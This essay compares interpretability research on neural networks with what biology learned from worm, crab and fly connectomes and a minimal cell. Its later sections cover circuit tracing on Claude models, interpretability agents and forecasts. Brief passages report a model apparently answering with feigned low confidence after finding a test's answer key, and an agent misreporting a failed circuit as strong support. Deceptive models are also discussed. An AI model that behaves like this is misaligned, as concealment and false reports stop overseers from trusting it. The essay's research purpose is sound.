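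### Several explanations for the same data

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested, on networks small enough to examine exhaustively, the assumption that a circuit perfectly reproducing a network's behaviour is the explanation for that behaviour.

One test used a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and answer 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but go through different intermediate steps.

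The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A set of neurons counted as a match only if patching it changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

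As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not reliably narrow them to one either. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, though only up to about four gates, so training on many tasks may reduce the number of interpretations of a large model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

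These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation, and many of the circuits may differ only in unimportant ways. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale needs to show why. Nanda's experience suggests it does not vanish. In the same interview, Nanda said that countless explanations often fit what researchers observe, and that it is easy to become attached to one. In one of Nanda's papers, the evidence for a hypothesis about a small network had looked very good, but later work showed that parts of the hypothesis were wrong.

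*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to decide between them, and researchers can help by restricting the kinds of explanation they consider. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone, so more than one explanation is correct and the mistake is to present one as complete. More varied interventions can reveal this. A new experiment can rule out explanations that had fitted perfectly but can't add any, so being able to intervene anywhere is an advantage here. But researchers have to think of experiments that would distinguish the candidates, and some explanations may be too symmetrical to distinguish.

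The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some passed by chance. The paper describes a similar problem with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and had learned nothing. A probe on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success, because a random network scrambles words without erasing them, and a probe can learn which scrambled words go with bad reviews. The same result from a trained network could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned to detect sentiment.

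Researchers can guard against this kind of error by repeating the analysis on copies of the network with random weights, the same control that exposed unreliable saliency maps. If the trained network gives a stronger result than each of 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

It may not matter that several explanations fit if they agree about everything people want to predict or change. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. It does matter for safety when explanations agree on every prompt researchers have tried but disagree on others.

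### Whether there is something to understand

When asked why such good access had not solved the problem, Nanda first said that it is hard to know what to look for. Nanda once worked out how a small network did clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network used trigonometry, in effect treating numbers as rotations. Nanda had no idea beforehand that it would work this way, and says that people who expect something else can become very confused.

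Nanda also pointed out that some questions have no known answer to check against. If a model makes a false statement, it may be lying, mistaken or following a crude rule of thumb, and researchers may have no independent way to tell which. Nanda therefore now puts more trust in work that succeeds at a practical task, such as using a technique to find a hidden goal faster than teams without it.

Some networks may have no explanation that people could grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers know essentially everything about how a network carries out its arithmetic, but not what algorithm the arithmetic implements. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, or perform well on examples they have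 not seen before. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a fairly strong case for expecting some structure. A network that only memorised its training examples would fail on new ones, so a network that generalises must have picked up regularities. These allow a description shorter than a full list of the network's behaviour. But a short description may not be understandable, and they note that compressing a computer file does not obviously make it easier to understand. They also acknowledge that networks may memorise some answers or rely on a jumble of rules of thumb, so the principle could hold for only some behaviours.

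Chess provides some evidence in its favour. DeepMind's AlphaZero, trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. In a study Nanda describes, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, and used them to teach the grandmasters one of its strategic concepts. The grandmasters, including former world champions, said they had learned something new. So people can sometimes learn a concept that a machine developed first. But Nanda knows of no other example and thinks chess is easier than most subjects.

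If the principle is false, neuroscience may face a similar problem. Lindsay asks what would make the brain any different if trained networks turned out to be beyond human understanding. The comparative claim could still hold in that case, because both fields would face the same limit. The sufficiency claim would be more doubtful, since researchers could have perfect records of a frontier model's computation and still be unable to explain the behaviour that worried them.

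## What biology learned when its data became nearly complete

The case for fast progress on neural networks assumes that poor access is a main reason biology has been slow. If so, biologists should have learned faster whenever their access suddenly improved. Several groups have gained such access. They mapped the full wiring of a worm's nervous system and later a fly's, recorded directly from a tiny circuit in the crab, and made a bacterium whose entire genome they had written themselves.

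### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986. According to Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, this took a decade, and researchers traced the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. The diagram shows which neurons meet at synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that acts on another. Like other connectomes, it leaves out how strong each connection is and does not reliably show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Biologists still learned a lot from it, including how particular circuits turn sensation into movement.

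Decades passed before anyone could compare the diagram with signals across most of the worm's head. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. This covered 23,433 neuron pairs, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

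They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate its sign. Pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more, but across all pairs the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The team next fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor, so the missing strengths could not fully explain the errors.

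This is partly because some signals do not travel through the wiring. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded to it, including three types that the wiring predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, those responses shrank or disappeared, and the wiring predicted the overall results somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and they think there are more.

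The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than any model based on wiring did, so better access brought better predictions. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them sluggish, so healthy worms may differ. The simulation's assumptions about how neurons behave could also account for some of the disagreement.

A neural network's weights are known exactly and no signal travels outside its connections, so it avoids both of the problems found in the worm. Researchers who study neural networks therefore start with better data than the atlas that worm biologists waited 37 years for, but they still have to work out what the signals mean.

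### The crab

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach. Biologists can remove it and keep it working in a dish, where they record from its neurons one by one. The ganglion produces two rhythms, and *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* describes how the faster one works. Three neurons act as a pacemaker and rhythmically inhibit two other types of neuron, which fire between bouts of inhibition.

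This is a good explanation, but it leaves out how strong the connections must be and how many ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current) each neuron needs. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tried more than 20 million combinations of such values in a simplified model with three cells. About 450,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, and some very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

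Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the important values also vary between real crabs, by a factor of two to six, and suggests that each animal has found its own way to produce a good enough rhythm. In the more recent simulations of *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, model circuits with closely matched rhythms also varied widely, with 7 of their 15 parameters spanning over 94 percent of the allowed range.

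This makes partial measurements hard to combine. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rhythm needs two values whose product is 1. Half the crabs have 2 and 0.5, and the other half have 0.5 and 2. If a biologist can measure only one value per crab and averages across many crabs, both averages will be about 1.25. Their product is about 1.56, so a model built from them fails even though every measurement was correct.

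Researchers can avoid this mistake with a neural network by reading all the values from the same network, although separately trained networks differ, as crabs do. Marder also found that crabs with different values all coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity. Their differences showed only when conditions became extreme enough to make the rhythm collapse. Two language models that pass the same tests could likewise behave differently on unusual inputs.

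The crab is mixed evidence that limited access held biologists back. They lacked a full set of values for any one animal. They would need one to predict when that animal's rhythm will fail, but they discovered without it that a pacemaker inhibits the other neurons. That explanation is useful partly because it leaves out the values that vary between crabs.

### The fly

The adult fruit fly provides the best evidence that more access speeds up discovery. The brain connectome published in 2024 contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Almost immediately, several teams had testable predictions from it or from other fly connectomes.

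In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the connectome into a simulation. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, raising or lowering the voltage of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The team took most other values from earlier research and chose only one themselves, the effect of a single synapse.

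When researchers simulated a taste of sugar, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 of 100 runs. The simulation also predicted that a group of taste neurons, which biologists had associated with attraction to salt, would discourage feeding. The researchers then activated those neurons in real flies, and this did discourage feeding.

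Of the 164 model predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because most of the predictions came from a screen that tested whether activating each of 106 cell types would make the fly extend its mouthparts. Only 14 did, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. In the screen, the model was right 95 percent of the time and found 10 of the 14. Outside the screen, it was right 84 percent of the time.

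Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 cell types that help the fly to see motion. They used earlier, partial wiring data, which left 734 values unknown, such as how quickly each cell type responds. They set these values by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, until the model could detect motion in film clips. Without using recordings from real flies, the trained models correctly predicted whether each of the 32 cell types for which biologists know the answer responds more to light or to dark. The models also identified the cells that detect the direction of motion. Models with the same wiring but random values still predicted responses to light and dark well, but not to direction.

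The wiring and the task together did not always determine how a cell type responds to motion. The team trained 50 models. In some, one cell type preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. All three groups of models did the task about equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. Recording from that one cell type in real flies was enough to choose between them, and the group that matched the recordings also had the right properties for two other cell types.

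Biologists have also made predictions by studying the wiring directly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) proposed that six cell types help the fly recognise shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026) found similar orientation preferences in a simulation, but this is weak support because the simulation used the same kind of wiring data. They wrote that nobody had confirmed the prediction in real neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey cite recordings from 2025 that confirmed it for one group of the cells, the Dm3 neurons.

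Kyllmann and Keesey list many other successes. In one, a simulation of the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) suggested that an untested neuron could drive rhythmic leg movements. When researchers activated it with light, the legs moved rhythmically. In another, researchers predicted from the wiring that certain neurons make the fly's escape circuit more excitable, and experiments confirmed it. Researchers would probably not have chosen these neurons without a connectome.

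### Where the fly models fail

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested how much a fly's wiring can explain without any training. They simulated the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept the values that Shiu and colleagues had used, and placed the simulation in a virtual body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. A version with shuffled connections, which preserved the number and signs of each neuron's connections, reached 18 percent.

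However, the simulated brain only determined whether the fly should approach the odour or avoid it. A hand-written rule decided which way to turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The test of separate pathways is more informative. The team chose 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour and wrote down beforehand what would count as success, and seven of them passed.

The failures are useful because most have identifiable causes. In the simulation, the neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump failed to activate its motor neuron, because the connectome leaves out a direct electrical connection between them. The pathway worked when the team added that connection by hand. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity on one side of the body, which the simulation can't reproduce because its neurons are silent until stimulated. Shiu and colleagues had the same problem with a neuron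 that apparently promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron.

The simulation also got smell wrong, in a different way. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the neurons that represent odours in the brain's learning centre respond to any one smell. In the simulation, 68 percent responded until Minnick and colleagues reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength. The software had also mislabelled a neuron that inhibits these cells as one that excites them.

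Even the wiring is less certain than it looks. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which maps a male fly's nervous system, estimates that correcting the automated reconstruction took 44 person-years. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies, and that these differences break trained models of the circuit.

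Neural networks supply everything missing from this list. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) shows how much connection strengths matter. It keeps the fly's wiring but trains the strength of each connection, and the network learns to add numbers such as 38 and 45. Nobody could tell from the wiring diagram alone that the network was doing addition.

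### The minimal cell

In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They had designed its genome on a computer, made the DNA chemically and put it into a cell. They knew every letter of the genome, could grow as many copies of the cell as they liked, and could delete any gene to see whether the cell survived. But they did not know the function of 149 genes, nearly a third of the total.

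The number has since fallen. By 2022 Bianchi and colleagues counted about 90 genes of unclear function among the 452 protein-coding genes in a slightly larger version of the cell, in *Toward the Complete Functional Characterization of a Minimal Bacterial Proteome*. That version restores some of the deleted genes because the original divided into cells of odd shapes and sizes. In 2021 Pelletier and colleagues found that normal division required seven of the restored genes together, and the exact function of five of them was unclear.

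The genome lists the cell's parts but not what they do. To find out, biologists have to learn which molecules each protein binds and how it affects them, and they cannot watch all of a cell's proteins at work. Researchers can observe every part of a neural network as it runs. But as the unexplained genes show, they can establish that a part of a cell or network is necessary without learning what it does.

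### How much of biology's slowness access explains

These cases support the view that poor access to data has been a main reason biology has been slow. Better data improved predictions about the worm and led biologists to neurons in the fly that they would probably not have thought to test. Many of the remaining failures have causes that a neural network's file would rule out, such as unknown connection strengths, wrong signs and signals outside the wiring.

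It is harder to tell from these cases whether access was the main reason. Methods for activating single neurons, software for tracing them and computers for simulating them all improved over the same period, so the connectomes do not explain all of the progress. Ba (2025) is also less encouraging about neuroscience as a whole, writing in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive" after a decade of major advances in recording brains. Ba thinks such theories may even have become harder to find as researchers moved from controlled experiments to studying animals behaving naturally.

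Successes in fly research also came mostly from circuits whose purpose biologists already knew, such as those for feeding, grooming and detecting motion. Lappalainen and colleagues had to specify the task their model would learn. For many components of a language model, researchers are trying to discover what the task is.

More access can also shift the delay from mapping a circuit to testing how it works. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, a partial map of the fly's motion circuit suggested several mechanisms and "launched a decade of experiments" to test them. Interpretability researchers should be able to run such tests much faster, since an equivalent experiment on a network takes seconds. They will save less time on thinking of mechanisms to test, which in the fly depended on decades of earlier work on what the circuit was for.

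## Model size, the turnover of models and automated experiments

Experiments that took fly biologists a decade would take seconds on a neural network. But a frontier model contains far more to explain than a fly's motion circuit, and its developer will replace it in much less than a decade.

### Comparing networks with brains

The table compares two language models with three nervous systems.

| System | Neurons | Connections |
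|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 7,000 synapses |
| Fruit fly brain | 139,255 | about 50 million synapses |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 100 trillion synapses or more |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 124 million weights |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.7 million | 405 billion weights |

Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many neurons as a fly's brain and 8,000 times as many connections. The human brain has some 13,000 times as many neurons as Llama and at least 250 times as many connections. Open models have grown since Llama 3.1. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights.

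These counts are not directly comparable. A weight is one fixed number, whereas a synapse changes strength with use, and one neuron often has several synapses onto another. An artificial neuron applies a simple function to its inputs, while a crab neuron has several kinds of ion channel and needs its own model. Each artificial neuron also has far more connections. A Llama neuron has 49,152 weights, three for every number in the residual stream, while a fly neuron makes about 360 synapses on average.

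Neither count shows how many separate things need explaining. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If a person needed one minute to understand each concept (an invented figure), a billion would take over 8,000 working years, compared with the 44 it took to correct the map of the male fly's nervous system.

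### Weight sharing

Some networks are easier to study than one would expect from their size, because they use the same weights many times. InceptionV1, for example, applies the same curve detector to every patch of an image, so researchers only have to understand that detector once.

According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, weight sharing often reduces the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. That is the main reason InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 of them, compared with 150 million neurons in the human visual area V1. Olah concludes that researchers can study all 1,000.

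The ratio of 150,000 to 1 overstates the advantage. Brains also repeat similar neurons across the visual field, though the copies are not exact, so biologists don't have to study 150 million neurons one at a time either. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's motion vision with just 64 cell types, many of which recur across the eye.

Language models share weights too, but across positions in a text. Llama 3.1 405B computes about 54 billion neuron values on a document of 8,000 tokens by reusing the same 6.7 million neurons at each token. Without this sharing, researchers would have to explain the neurons at the fifth token separately from those at the five-thousandth. But the layers don't share weights with each other, and nobody has found a short list of types that covers a language model's neurons the way 64 types cover the fly's motion vision. Neuronpedia is a public website for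 exploring models' internals. In November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it had 1.3 million community explanations and 8.6 million neurons from nine models, about 30% more neurons than Llama 3.1 405B has alone.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott want an explanation to fit in a person's short-term memory, which limits it to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, over a billion times as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the odd cases that no simple rule covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

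Some explanations have failed outside the cases researchers first tried. In a 2021 study, the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of text. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla uses for one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

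The argument makes a convincing case that one paragraph can't fully explain a model, but biologists don't have a complete one-paragraph explanation of any organism either. Their explanations come in layers, as in the yeast map, where someone interested in DNA repair can study that branch and ignore most of the others. An explanation can also be limited to a single question. A few sentences about how a model adds numbers could cover millions of sums, even if they don't explain how it translates French.

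A reader objected to this reply in a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao, the first author of the study of sparse models. The reader argued that to be certain of the answer to even one question, a researcher has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing the whole model. For much the same reason, Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee a model is not deceptive. Finding one mechanism is enough to show that a model represents Texas when asked about Dallas, but showing that something is absent requires ruling out every mechanism that could produce it.

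### Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a large attempt to answer specific questions about a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a transcoder to imitate the model's layers of neurons, using features that are easier to label than neurons. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Each node is an active feature, and arrows show how strongly features affect one another and the choice of one output token. The graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. A researcher groups the remaining features by meaning and tests the explanation by changing those features in the real model.

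In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped activate features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

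The researchers had also expected Haiku to write a rhyming line of verse without planning its ending, but they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. It gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases, a trained researcher could often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour and a half per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer separately would take one person about nine months.

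Even when the method worked, it left much of the computation unexplained. It showed what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it. For example, one model correctly chose (B) 1945 when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct answer, but not how it had determined that 1945 was right.

Some gaps come from the transcoder, because anything it fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but is itself unexplained. In one test, a model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features, although these can matter. Haiku can answer a question about Michael Jordan partly because recognising his name switches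 off its "can't answer" features.

The transcoder can also compute an answer differently from the model it imitates. In a test on a smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with their largest transcoder and compared the most probable next token with the original model's. The two matched on 50 percent of prompts, in a sample that excluded tokens that were very easy for the original model to predict or that it got wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using this method could easily miss the computation that matters.

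### What later work has added

Researchers have filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds this information to the graphs. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that a model's own neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, so researchers can trace circuits without first training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders by their own measures, so it is not settled which is better. But using neurons saves a lot of training work each time a new model comes out.

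Reading a graph also takes less labour than it used to. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They tested the method on a small Google model with 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In 97 cases, the method found a group of features for the unstated state or country. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier researchers had found.

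Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *ADAG* and recovered the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each description of a group of features by how well another model could use it to predict the measured effects. Automatic descriptions of what activates a group did about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. Automatic descriptions of what a group does to the output did better than human ones, with 0.81 against 0.65.

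A feature can still have a plausible label and play no part in a model's answer. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and favour green-related words. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and suppressed one feature, the answer changed to "Red". Suppressing the other changed nothing, because it concerns colour codes in programming.

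The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, one feature affected the answer to a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rank the features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5 on average, Opus scored 0.446 with the usual information about each feature and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one influences. The test was small, but it suggests that the usual labels are a poor guide to which features affect an answer.

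Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Researchers reduced the number by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before looking for features. A model acting as judge rated the averaged features the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But they were worse for picking that turn out of ten, with a success rate of 74 percent, compared with 95 percent for ordinary features.

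Other tools interpret a model without studying its mechanism. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI systems that learn to put another model's activations into words. When Claude Mythos Preview accidentally found the answer key to a test, one of these tools indicated that the model was giving its answer with low confidence to avoid looking suspicious. Such information could be very useful for safety. But the overview points out that the interpreting system is itself a black box, guesses when it is unsure, and can't explain how the model works.

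### Findings that outlast a model

Biologists could still test the worm's 1986 wiring diagram in 2023, because the worm had hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Anthropic published its study of the model, and by May 2026 the company's researchers were reporting experiments on Haiku 4.5. Anyone with a copy of an old model can keep studying it, as researchers do with GPT-2 small, so turnover barely weakens the comparative claim. But the sufficiency claim is about frontier models, and an old finding helps there only if it also holds for the new model.

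Some findings carry over from one model to another. The two-step route from a city to its state and then to the state's capital appears in models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing. Some structure may become clearer in larger models. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

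Arithmetic is less encouraging, because a researcher who knew how one model adds could easily be wrong about the next. Nanda's small network added numbers as on a clock, by treating them as rotations. Lindsey and colleagues cite later studies that found a different method, called "Pizza", in some other small transformers, and a collection of rules of thumb in larger language models. Haiku uses two routes in parallel, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit.

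The details of how one network works carry over least to other networks. Neuron 4c:447 detects cars in InceptionV1, but the same number doesn't identify a car detector in other networks, and researchers have to train new transcoders for each model. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether the mechanisms they found also occur in other models.

New models may also start to improve faster. METR has assessed the acceleration of research and development at one leading company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If models improved twice as fast, four years of advances would take two, and interpretability might have to advance twice as fast for the sufficiency claim to hold. But AI that speeds up the development of new models could speed up interpretability too.

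### Agents that run experiments

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for AI agents to study because an experiment on a network is just a computer program. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy, mistakes do no lasting damage, and anyone can repeat a surprising result exactly. Yeast biologists needed robots to run experiments at a large scale, and they still had to wait for colonies to grow.

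Ho's case for optimism relies partly on automation. In Goodfire's 2025 essay, he guessed that fewer than 150 people worked full-time on interpretability, and argued that automation would let interpretability tools keep up with frontier models. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. A verification agent checks the results, and faulty work goes back for another attempt.

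Running experiments has proved easier to automate than interpreting them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asked ten frontier agents to find features for given concepts using sparse autoencoders. The agents often misread their measurements and had trouble separating a concept from the format of the text it appeared in. Some of the features they chose made the model's writing worse. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* likewise notes that finding circuits is increasingly automated, but explaining them still largely requires people.

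Agents' reports also need to be checked against their experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that reported that a circuit strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit had performed worse than random. Automated evaluators caught the error by comparing the conclusion with the results. Agreement with human experts is also not enough to validate an agent's explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may be recalling the published explanation, and that the human explanation may itself be subjective.

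Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia for roughly $50, which could have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand, and used a stronger model to choose ten for people to examine. Only two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", apparently because it was about to name a river. The stronger model may have rejected better graphs among the other 990.

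Better agents may overcome many of these problems, and agents should improve along with the models they study. Safety researchers then have to consider whether they can trust the agents. A deceptive model would be a poor choice to investigate a copy of itself, but a different model might be worse at interpreting it.

### Forecasts

In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, reliable diagnosis could come at least three years after the systems that most need it. Amodei recognises this problem and calls for more interpretability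 research and for export controls on chips, which might gain a year or two.

Ho also believes the tools can arrive in time, but calls the timeline uncertain. Nanda no longer expects full understanding and has moved towards practical tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

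Gao still defends trying to understand networks fully, partly because future AI will probably look very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may then stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. It had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the neurons. Gao's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. However, these are new models built to be easier to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing ones.

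Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised. The essay's next milestone is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Another commenter, who supports the ambitious approach, would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. That standard is reasonable for basic science, but the research would help with the frontier models of the next few years only if AI labour shortened those ten years considerably.

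## Modularity in evolved organisms and in trained networks

How long it takes to understand a large system depends on its organisation as well as its size. A system is modular if its parts form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. Modularity lets biologists learn a great deal about the heart while ignoring the liver. If training does not produce such groups, networks could be harder to understand than organisms in a way that better measurements would not fix.

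The standard measure of modularity is called Q. For a given division of a system into groups,

Q = the sum, over all groups, of (share of all connections that lie inside the group − (share of all connection ends in the group)²).

The formula subtracts the fraction of connections expected inside each group by chance. If the two ends of each connection were paired at random, a group with half of all the ends would contain about a quarter of the connections (½ × ½). Suppose a network has two equal groups, and 90 percent of its connections run inside a single group. Each group then contains 45 percent of the connections and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. If only half of the connections ran inside the groups, Q would be 0.

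Software searches for the division with the highest Q. It can usually find a division with Q above 0 even in a random network, so a network's Q means little until researchers compare it with the values for similar random networks.

Modules make a system easier to study because they reduce the number of interactions to check. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs. If the parts form ten modules of ten, and each module affects the others only as a unit, there are 450 pairs of parts within modules and 45 pairs of modules, a tenth as many in total. The reduction is far greater for larger combinations. A hundred parts have about 10³⁰ subsets, but ten separate groups of ten have about 10,000 in total.

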